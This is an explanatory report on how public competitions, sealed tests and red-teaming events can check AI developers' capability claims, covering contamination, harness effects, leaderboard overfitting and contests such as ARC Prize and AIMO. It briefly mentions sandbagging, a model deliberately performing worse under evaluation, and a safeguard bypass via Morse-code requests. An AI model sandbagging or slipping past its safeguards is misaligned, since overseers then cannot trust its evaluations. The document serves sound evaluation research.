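# Public Competitions and Red-Teaming Events as a Check on AI Developers' Claims

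## What these events are and which claims they can test

AI developers usually release a new model with published claims about how it scored on standard tests, how it compares with rival models or people, how well its safeguards hold against misuse, and which dangerous things it cannot do. Outsiders often have only one figure to rely on. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, a single party had reported all the results. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

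A public evaluation event is one way to get a second figure to compare with the developer's own. It is a test that outsiders can observe, held at a set time, with questions or attacks that come from people other than the developer. Examples include mathematics contests with sealed problems, forecasting tournaments, the challenges run by DARPA (the US military's research agency), and contests in which members of the public try to make a chatbot break its rules. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition more narrowly, as parallel attempts by independent teams, within a fixed period, at a task with an objective scoring function. Attacks on a chatbot often have no such function, so someone has to judge whether the chatbot misbehaved.

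These events are adversarial in the weak sense that the people who set the questions or mount the attacks do not share the developer's interest in the result, though they need not be hostile. A developer gains from a high score, whereas a problem-setter is embarrassed when a problem turns out to be easy or already online, and an attacker wins a prize only by breaking something. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places testers on a spectrum from first-party (the developer's own staff) through second-party (contractors) to third-party (independent outsiders). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes the value of third parties to their lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer.

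Hiring outsiders does not by itself supply that independence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, so the developer controls the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what those evaluators may publish. A public event reduces the developer's control because outsiders know the test took place and can ask for the result.

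### What is under test

A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to the developer's servers and reading what comes back. An organiser can therefore test an open-weight model on a machine with no internet connection, but has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed one.

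Many tests now measure a model together with its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A score is therefore incomplete unless the harness is named. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread between the six leading models when all of them used the standard harness. The size of the effect is disputed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) held the model fixed, swapped harnesses and found differences of only 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved, most of them indistinguishable from zero. The amount of text the model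 processed per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to forty. The effect probably depends on the tasks and on which harnesses are compared.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools, more computing time or further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier coding test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's score, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

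Then there is what the model has already seen. A leak is any route by which a system or its makers get information about the test that they should not have. Contamination is the commonest kind, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the organisers keep from developers and from training data until they test the system. Angulo and colleagues argue that this remedy closes only one route of five:

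- The questions themselves reach the training data. Holding them out prevents this.
- The documents from which someone wrote the questions are in the training data, so a secret question can have a public source.
- The model's training ran on past the event that settled the answer, and a supposed prediction becomes recall.
- The questions are new but follow a pattern so common in training that the model can answer by template.
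- The system finds the answer during the test, on the web or in files left lying in the test environment.

Organisers have developed stricter variants of the held-out test. They never send the questions in a private set to a developer's servers, so in practice they cannot use it to test closed models. A semi-private set is also hidden, but organisers send it to those servers under agreed conditions. In a prospective test, entrants submit their answers before the correct ones exist or before anyone knows them.

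### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is a developer's public statement of what a system can do, cannot do, or will withstand. These claims come in four kinds, which need quite different evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states the general principle that a test bears on one particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence.

The simplest claim is a score, such as "our model gets 90% on this test". To support it, a developer has to name the model version, the harness and the amount of elicitation, and give some reason to think that the model had not seen the answers. Developers and researchers seldom do all of this. When Angulo and colleagues had outside coders review 41 model reports and evaluation papers, 13% stated the elicitation effort and none addressed all five routes of contamination. Going from the score to the ability that the test's name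 suggests is a further, unstated inference, which needs separate evidence that the questions represent that ability.

A comparison requires testing both parties under the same conditions. For rival models, Zhang and colleagues accept either putting every model in one harness or varying the harnesses systematically and reporting how much of the difference each factor explains. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under changed conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in its particular harness, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10. The same data can therefore be strong evidence that one product beats another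 but very weak evidence that its underlying model is better.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that comparisons with people give the human participants the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part and how their test differed from the model's. Burnell and colleagues also propose a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, which suits a claim about ordinary human ability but not a claim to match specialists.

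Claims about safeguards concern the measures that stop a system from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. Red-teaming tests these claims by having people deliberately try to make a system break its rules or fail. One repeatable break refutes the claim that a safeguard cannot be broken, but a week without a break supports only a claim about those attackers, that week and that prize. Success rates are easy to misread. If a single attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will work about 40% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if both validly measure the attribute in question, which running the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee. A safeguard that amateurs break 5% of the time may well be weaker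 than one that specialists break 20% of the time.

Claims of absence, such as that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, are the hardest to test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out harmful capabilities, and mentions a system that was found only after release to give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, because the testers did not elicit it well, or because it is "sandbagging", the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) term for performing worse under evaluation than elsewhere. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reading such results as lower bounds on what the model can do. Claims of absence are even harder to support for open-weight models,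 because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to estimate what a model could do after such retraining, and cites evidence that the gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions widens as models grow.

A public event can refute a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it is poorly suited to confirming that claim. Thorough elicitation of such an ability produces methods that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes may be too sensitive to share.

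### Five design choices

Having outsiders write the questions does not fully prevent a developer from preparing for them, because the developer may still have the questions and answers before the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems written by outside mathematicians, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributors did not know this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's result.

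The next choice is who runs the system. Developers know how to get the most out of their own models, and their figures tend to be higher. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares Anthropic's figure of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a coding test with 77.6% in the best open-source harness, and attributes gaps of this size to the harness rather than the model. The developer could be inflating its results, or everyone else could be eliciting too little from the model, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. An organiser who runs a closed model also gives up the secrecy of the questions. Sculley and colleagues advise treating a test as leaked once anyone sends it to a model over a network.

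Grading can change a result by more than the gap between rivals. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had stopped using a coding test used across the industry because of contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or roughly one in six tasks across the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

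Entry is usually voluntary, so a developer who expects to do badly can decline to enter, and the ranking then covers only those who chose to take part. Organisers can avoid this problem by testing open-weight models, which they can do without anyone's permission, and to some extent by testing closed models to which anyone can buy access.

Last, the system tested may not be the one released to the public. Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the public could download, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, configuration and conditions evaluated, and would require a new review after every update.

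### Four verdicts

An event can leave a developer's claim in one of four states.

- **Confirmed**: the event tested the claim as the developer stated it, and the result agrees.
- **Narrowed**: the ability or protection is real, but at a lower level or under fewer conditions than the developer stated.
- **Refuted**: the result contradicts the claim, and no modest reduction would rescue it.
- **Untested**: the event produced no evidence on the claim either way, perhaps because it used another version of the system or because the developer did not enter.

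Whether a result narrows a claim or refutes it is partly a matter of judgement and depends on how the claim is worded. A developer who writes "cannot" leaves much less room for narrowing than one who writes "rarely does".

### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, announces that its new model scores 90% on a published test of 100 contract-law questions, and advertises "expert-level" legal knowledge. Halden ran the test itself, using its own testing software.

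Organisers of a public event commission 100 new questions on the same syllabus and keep them sealed. Halden runs the same system on them under supervision, and it scores 76. Contamination is the obvious suspect, but the new paper might simply be harder. To check, the organisers give both papers to an older model whose training ended before the first paper appeared, and its score falls from 60 to 55. So difficulty explains perhaps 5 of the 14 lost points, and contamination is the likeliest explanation for most of the other 9. (With only 100 questions, chance could also account for a few points.)

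Next, the organisers run Halden's model in the harness they use for every entrant, and it scores 70. Halden objects that the harness does not suit its model, which may be true. The 76 is the better estimate of what the system can do with Halden's help, but comparisons with rival systems should use the 70.

An audit of the original paper then finds 15 wrong answers in the key. A lawyer who answered every question correctly would have scored 85. To reach 90, Halden's model must have matched the key on at least 5 questions where the key is wrong. It could have made the same mistakes as the authors, but memorising the key is a simpler explanation.

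Halden comes first at the event, although two of its four main rivals did not enter. Its system answered each question fifty times and submitted the most common answer, whereas paying customers get one attempt. With one attempt per question, it scores 64. Twenty practising lawyers averaged 72 on the new exam paper without reference books, while Halden's system could search a legal database throughout.

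The literal announcement is confirmed, since anyone who reruns the published test gets 90%. Most readers would have taken it to mean that the model answers nine in ten contract-law questions correctly. That claim is narrowed to about three in four at Halden's best settings and fewer than two in three for a customer. "Expert-level" is untested until the lawyers and the model are compared with the same access to the database. Any claim to lead the field is also untested against the two absent rivals. If Halden had claimed that its model cannot help anyone forge a contract, that would be untested too, because nobody at the event tried to get such help from it.

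## Why a hidden test works and how it wears out

A system's score on 100 test questions is useful because it estimates how the system would do on all the similar questions the organisers might have asked. Sampling theory gives the likely error in this estimate, provided that the organisers drew the questions at random and nobody used the questions or their answers to build the system. Keeping the test hidden protects the second condition.

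### Sampling error

Suppose a system has a true success rate p and answers n independent questions, each marked right or wrong. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 75% and 100 questions, that is √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 67% and 83%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

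Comparisons between two systems are less noisy than this suggests if both answer the same questions. Suppose one scores 78 and the other 72. If they took different tests, the standard error of the 6-point gap would be 6.1 points, and the gap would mean very little. If they took the same test and disagreed on only ten questions, eight of which the leader got right, the standard error would fall to 3.1 points. The gap would then be much better evidence that the leader is stronger, though still not overwhelming.

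Even so, the top of a ranking is often a near-tie. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They compared the top submission with each of the next nine on 8,400 fresh examples. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

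### The best of ten

If ten entries all have a true rate of 75%, the one that comes top does so by luck. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's expected score is 1.54 standard errors above its true rate. On a 100-question test that is 6.7 points, which puts the winner's expected score at about 82%.

Errors are rarely independent when entries answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that are easy for current systems, every score rises, which doesn't help any entry beat the others. Only luck that the entries don't share adds to the winner's bonus. If their errors have a correlation of r, the bonus is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

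*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Those figures imply a correlation r of about 0.6, which would cut the bonus for the best of ten from 1.5 standard errors to about 1. The table shows the effect for systems with a true rate of 75%.

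| Questions | Standard error (points) | Best-of-ten bonus, independent errors | Best-of-ten bonus, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

(The shared luck does not go away. It can still make the whole field look several points too good or too bad.)

The ten entries can all come from one developer, who gets the same boost in score by trying ten prompts and reporting the best one, or by testing several private variants of a model on LM Arena and publishing only the winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for prompts, using eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. Reported scores for the best-looking prompt were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of that gap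 arises because the reference value averages over the shortlisted prompts instead of picking one. But a couple of points can matter. In one of the four settings, the inflated scores correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases.

If the entries are fixed in advance, an organiser can allow for all this with a small margin of error. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound, under which the chance that any of k scores on a test of n questions is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 questions and ten entries, all ten scores are within 1.7 points of the truth with 95% probability. With a million entries, the margin grows only to 3.0 points.

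### How scores give the answers away

That bound no longer holds once people use earlier scores to choose their next entry. On a test of n yes/no questions with exact scores, a team that changes one answer and resubmits can tell from the new score whether the change was right. The team can therefore recover the whole answer key in n + 1 submissions, even if the organisers never publish any answers.

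Blum and Hardt describe a faster method, the boosting attack. The attacker submits k answer sheets filled in at random, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. The surviving sheets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. The gain in score grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. By a rough calculation, 400 random sheets would lift the score on a 4,000-question test from 50% to about 57%, with no knowledge of the subject. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the organiser held 12,000 answers and used 4,000 of them for the public ranking. The final sheet did far better than chance on those 4,000 but not on the other 8,000.

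Honest work can have the same effect when a team repeatedly tries changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, simulated an analyst who picks variables that seem to predict a label and checks each choice against a holdout, meaning data set aside for testing. The labels were random, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. After the analyst had selected 500 variables this way, accuracy on the 10,000-example holdout appeared to be over 63%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting and distinguishes it from contamination, because it can happen even if the test questions never enter the training data.

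### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. Their mechanism works on error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 point, and starts with no posted result.
2. A team submits an entry, and the organiser privately computes its error rate on the hidden test.
3. If that rate beats the team's best posted rate by more than the step, the organiser posts the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
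4. Otherwise the organiser posts the old best again, and the team learns only that it has not improved by enough.

Suppose a team's posted error rate is 40%. An entry with 39.6% leaves it unchanged because the improvement is less than a full point. An entry with 38.7% lowers the posted rate to 39%, and a later entry with 38.2% leaves it there because 38.2 is less than a full point below 39.

With a step of 1 percentage point, the posted error rate can fall only about a hundred times, however many entries the team sends in. The whole history of the ranking therefore fits into a fairly short description, which limits the number of ways the feedback could have steered the team. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a well-chosen step, the posted best stays close to the true best, with an error of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k entries and n test examples. This error depends on the number of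 entries only through its logarithm, whereas the boosting attack makes the error of an ordinary ranking grow with the square root of the number of entries.

This guarantee is loose. For 1,000 entries and 4,000 questions, the expression comes to about 0.16, or 16 points, before any constant factor. The mechanism did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, requiring a new entry to beat the old best by more than one standard error on the same questions. Under a boosting attack, its scores were off by no more than chance would explain. They then re-ran 1,785 real submissions to the Kaggle photo contest through it, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but the re-run could not show much benefit because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

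The Ladder gives most entrants no useful score, because it guarantees accuracy only for the best entry so far. The best score it posts also reveals a little about the hidden test data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits this score and proposes posting a resampled estimate of it instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the mechanism, so that the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−0.4) rather than n^(−1/3).

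### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues had already worked on a more general version of the problem, where an analyst wants a trustworthy answer to every query, not only to those that set a new record. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the hidden data, or holdout. The analyst can use a separate training set freely and asks Thresholdout, for instance, how accurate a model is. Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the training set and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

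The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the truth, whatever strategy the analyst follows. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask a vast number of questions, provided that few of them reveal that the training figure is wrong. The proof uses differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about confidential records. The noise ensures that replacing any one record would barely change the probability of any reply, so the analyst cannot learn much about any one hidden answer.

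"The truth" here means the true value for the population from which the organisers drew the holdout. The guarantee covers only information leaked through Thresholdout's own replies, so it gives no protection if the answers are also on the web.

### What happened on Kaggle

This suggests that public rankings should quickly become unreliable. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) tested this on Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle splits each hidden test into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit answers to the whole test without knowing which questions are in which part. They see only their public score during the contest, and the private score decides the winner. If entrants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

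Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. For the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, they compared public and private accuracy for all submissions, then for the top tenth, and finally checked whether the gaps were larger than a random split of the questions would produce.

They found very little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 contests, private accuracy closely tracked public accuracy across all submissions. The exception had a non-random split. The average gap was within 2 points in all but five contests, and these small gaps were spread roughly evenly around zero. The five were the contest with the non-random split and four whose test sets were very small or effectively small. One of those four had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps in the most popular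 contests were about 1 point at most, and in one of these contests private accuracy was higher than public accuracy, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. However, the comparison with chance showed more large gaps than a random split should produce, especially among the top submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a survey of the site's first 15 years, also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though they diverged widely in some contests, including one on brain tumours.

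Overfitting was probably this small in large part because the test sets were big. The most popular of the 34 contests had 35,247 submissions but also 249,344 public test examples, so the standard error was 0.1 points or less and there was hardly any noise to exploit. Mania and colleagues showed that similarity between entries also helps, because similar entries share most of their luck. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst possible inflation shrinks as the number of possible answers per question grows. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Kaggle's entrants also had a strong reason not to chase the public score, since the prize depended on the private one.

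Several of these explanations are weaker for tests of language models. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and a 100-question exam falls far short of that. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which this kind of overfitting was most common on datasets of around 1,000 examples or fewer. The incentive can also reverse, because a developer may gain more from a high public score than it loses from a disappointing private one.

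The self-imposed Ladder may also give less protection when a benchmark reports many scores instead of one. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the level needed for unrestricted adaptive queries. They also tested attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each entry assigned every question at random to one of two models, and the attacker combined the entries that the feedback favoured. When the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks needed thousands of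 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar.

When an event is held once, with new questions and one submission per entrant, there is little risk of adaptive overfitting, and sampling error is the main statistical concern. The risk of overfitting returns if the organisers reuse the questions the next year or let entrants check their scores during the event.

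### Contamination is a separate problem

The Kaggle result doesn't show that old tests are safe to keep using for models trained on the internet, though it is sometimes read that way. Roelofs and colleagues measured the difference between scores on the public and private parts of the same test, and this method cannot detect contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the answers in each part and gets 70% of the remaining questions right. It scores 76% on both parts, so the method finds no gap even though both scores are 6 points too high.

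The contestants in that study mostly trained models for the specific task, without first training them on much of the web. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, were "deeply surprised" by the finding but accept it. They consider leaks the bigger problem for current models, because every major language model they had tested had detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. So the private part of a test set that provided good evidence in 2019 may be useless for evaluating a model trained since.

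They also object to the sampling theory itself. It assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training data, so a test question that closely resembles a training example is legitimate. They argue that the interesting question for a language model is how it handles tasks unlike anything it has seen, so organisers should avoid such resemblance. This seems right for claims about reasoning, but less so for a product whose users mostly bring routine tasks. It also means that a gap between public and hidden scores, such as those ARC Prize reports for its reasoning puzzles, can have several causes: memorised questions, repeated tuning against the public set, or harder hidden questions.

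### What success and failure can show

If a system fails all of 100 independent tasks, its true success rate on such tasks is below 3% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the model with the prompt, harness and computing budget used in the test. The model might exceed it with a better prompt or harness, or a larger budget.

A model's ability is roughly the best result it achieves across all the set-ups someone might reasonably try. One success is therefore enough to show that the ability exists under those conditions, as long as luck and leaks are implausible, but a failure rules out only the set-up that failed, because the cause may be weak elicitation. (If an expert picked out the best of many answers, the conditions include the expert.) Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' data on prompts show how hard it is to tell weak elicitation from a lack of ability. On the mathematics questions,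 automatic tuning raised one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 24.9% to 30.2%, while the same procedure took Yi-1.5 from 19.6% to 19.3%. Someone who had seen only the default scores could not have predicted this difference, and a different search method might still have improved Yi-1.5.

Trying many set-ups helps elicit what a model can do, but reporting the best score inflates the result, which is the best-of-ten problem. Testers can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one batch of questions and measuring it on another.

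How much a model's failure counts as evidence depends on who was trying to get the model to perform and whether they wanted it to succeed. A developer that runs its own model at a contest it hopes to win has both the expertise and the motive to get the best out of it, so a poor result is fairly strong evidence of a real limit. The same result is weaker evidence if the organiser ran the model in a generic harness. When the test is for a dangerous ability, a developer that has publicly said its model lacks that ability has a motive to see it fail, so its failed attempts should count for less than those of testers who win a prize for succeeding.

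## Offline competitions with sealed test questions

In older Kaggle contests, entrants received the test questions without the answers, ran their models on their own computers and uploaded the results. This format is unreliable for testing language models, because a team could answer the questions by hand or pass them to a stronger model than the rules allow. Kaggle's code competitions prevent both by having entrants submit their software, which Kaggle then runs on questions hidden from them.

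### How a code competition works

The ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles made of coloured grids, runs roughly as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, some practice puzzles and the hardware limits. In 2026 an entry on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could use four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours, according to *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a system built to those limits.
2. Each team develops its system on its own computers, with internet access and as much computing power as it can afford.
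3. The team uploads a notebook (a file of runnable code) and the weights of any model it uses.
4. Kaggle runs the notebook on its own machines with no internet connection. The software gets the hidden puzzles only during this run.
5. Kaggle marks the answers and posts a score on a public leaderboard. The team can revise its entry and try again.
6. After the deadline, Kaggle ranks the entries on a second hidden set.
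7. Winners publish their code. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a team that refuses is out of the contest.

The live leaderboard uses 120 semi-private puzzles, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains. The official ranking is based on another 120 puzzles, the private set, according to *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for entrants.

This shuts out closed models. Entrants can use open-weight models, but have to make them fit the hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 350 gigabytes, but four L4 chips have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which are active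 at a time), stored the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original.

### The case for a gold standard

Sculley and colleagues argue that a test cannot be both reproducible and robust. Outsiders can repeat the test and check the result only if the organisers publish the questions, but published questions will end up in training data. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility and have organisers repeat the procedure with new questions each time.

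Competitions suit this approach because all entries are tested on the new questions at the same time. A research group that tests one idea after another may spend months on each, and by then the questions may have leaked. In a competition, hundreds or thousands of teams try their ideas in parallel, and teams that reach similar results by similar methods have in effect replicated each other's work. Entrants also discuss their methods and failures in public. The median featured competition on Kaggle drew 1,400 forum messages in the year before the paper.

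The paper's strictest rule is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has sent it "over the wire" to a model, even if the developer offers settings that stop it from storing customers' prompts. An organiser who relies on those settings has to trust the developer not to change its policy, and every researcher who handles the questions to use the settings correctly every time.

The rule against reusing questions seems sensible, but it still allows each question to be used once. An organiser could send fresh questions to every closed model on the same day and then retire them, so each model would answer questions that were new to it. The rule is therefore a weaker argument for excluding closed models than it first appears, although it does make testing them expensive, since every round needs a new set of questions.

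Sculley and colleagues answer four objections. One is that the new benchmarks already appearing almost daily might supply enough fresh questions. They reply that publication spoils each benchmark, so the timing of the test is what matters. Another is that LM Arena already serves this purpose because its visitors keep supplying new questions. They think an anonymous crowd can't match specialists' expertise and careful test design.

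They accept that, for highly specialised uses, only performance in real products counts, but argue that the field learns more from controlled tests that everyone can see. Their example of a contest with practical value is OpenVaccine, in which entrants took four weeks to achieve a 25% improvement in predicting how fast mRNA vaccines degrade. The hosts then found that the winning methods also worked on much longer RNA sequences than those in the contest.

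The remaining objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries. Sculley and colleagues reply that whenever they combined a contest's submissions, the result barely beat the best single entry, so the teams had already extracted nearly everything they could. But combining entries can only show what the existing approaches have in common. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score was 24% at the 2025 deadline and 91% a year later. Better open-weight models probably account for much of that rise, so it doesn't contradict a claim about what entrants could do in 2025, but it does show how quickly a contest result can go out of date.

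Google owns Kaggle, as the paper acknowledges, and all its authors work or used to work there. They are recommending their own product, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. For offline contests the conflict of interest seems mild, because outside hosts set the task and the winners publish their code. The conflict would be much more serious if Kaggle held the sealed questions for a contest between Google's Gemini and its closed rivals.

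### Accidental leaks

Running entries offline does not protect against clues in the test data that give away the answers. Sculley and colleagues describe several such leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle contests, even though competent, careful organisers set them up.

In the SETI Breakthrough Listen contest, entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and had not reset the timestamps, so entrants could predict a file's label from its timestamp. A difference in rounding also revealed the labels. The organisers had matched the average and spread of the artificial signals to those of the background, but their code produced the signals as 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit numbers. This shifted the averages and spreads very slightly, which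 alone was enough to tell the two classes apart.

In the LANL Earthquake Prediction contest, information about the test data leaked through a research paper that included some summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it. In another contest, on predicting how fast AI programs run, the organisers had shuffled two of the five groups of data with the same random seed. Teams found that they could improve their scores by applying the order of one group to the other.

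Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions deal with leaks unusually well because thousands of teams find them quickly and tell everyone. The earthquake contest fits this argument less well, since the few teams that found the paper gained from it. A team competing for a prize has a reason to keep such a discovery to itself, and nobody knows how many leaks have gone unreported.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

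The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) offers $5 million for the first AI model to match an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist in an approved contest. XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds it, also pays for smaller "progress prizes" on Kaggle. An international team of mathematicians writes new problems for these competitions. Teams must publish their code, methods, data and model parameters to be eligible for a prize.

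Team Numina won the first round in 2024, against a field of 1,161 teams. It received $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. It scored 29 out of 50, according to Wizwand's *AIMO*, an unofficial list of benchmark results. The second round raised the difficulty to national olympiad level and used 100 new problems, according to the announcement quoted in Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024). A team from Nvidia won it in 2025 with 34 out of 50.

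For the third round, Kaggle gave each entry five hours for 50 problems and one Nvidia H100, a much more powerful chip than the L4. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a system built for these limits around gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. The system had a little under six minutes per problem to make up to eight attempts in parallel, each of which could write and run code. It stopped early if four attempts gave the same answer. Otherwise, it chose an answer by a vote that gave more weight to the attempts in which the model had been more confident.

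The leaders had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. Wizwand lists the winner's final score as 46, one short of the 47 needed for the largest prize, worth about $1.6 million.

With only 50 problems, a gap of one or two between teams means very little, because the score of a system with a true success rate of 80% has a standard error of almost three problems. The first-round rules handled this noise well by requiring a score of 47 on both the public and the private leaderboard. A system that solves 90% of such problems on average would reach 47 on one set about a quarter of the time, but on two independent sets only about 6% of the time.

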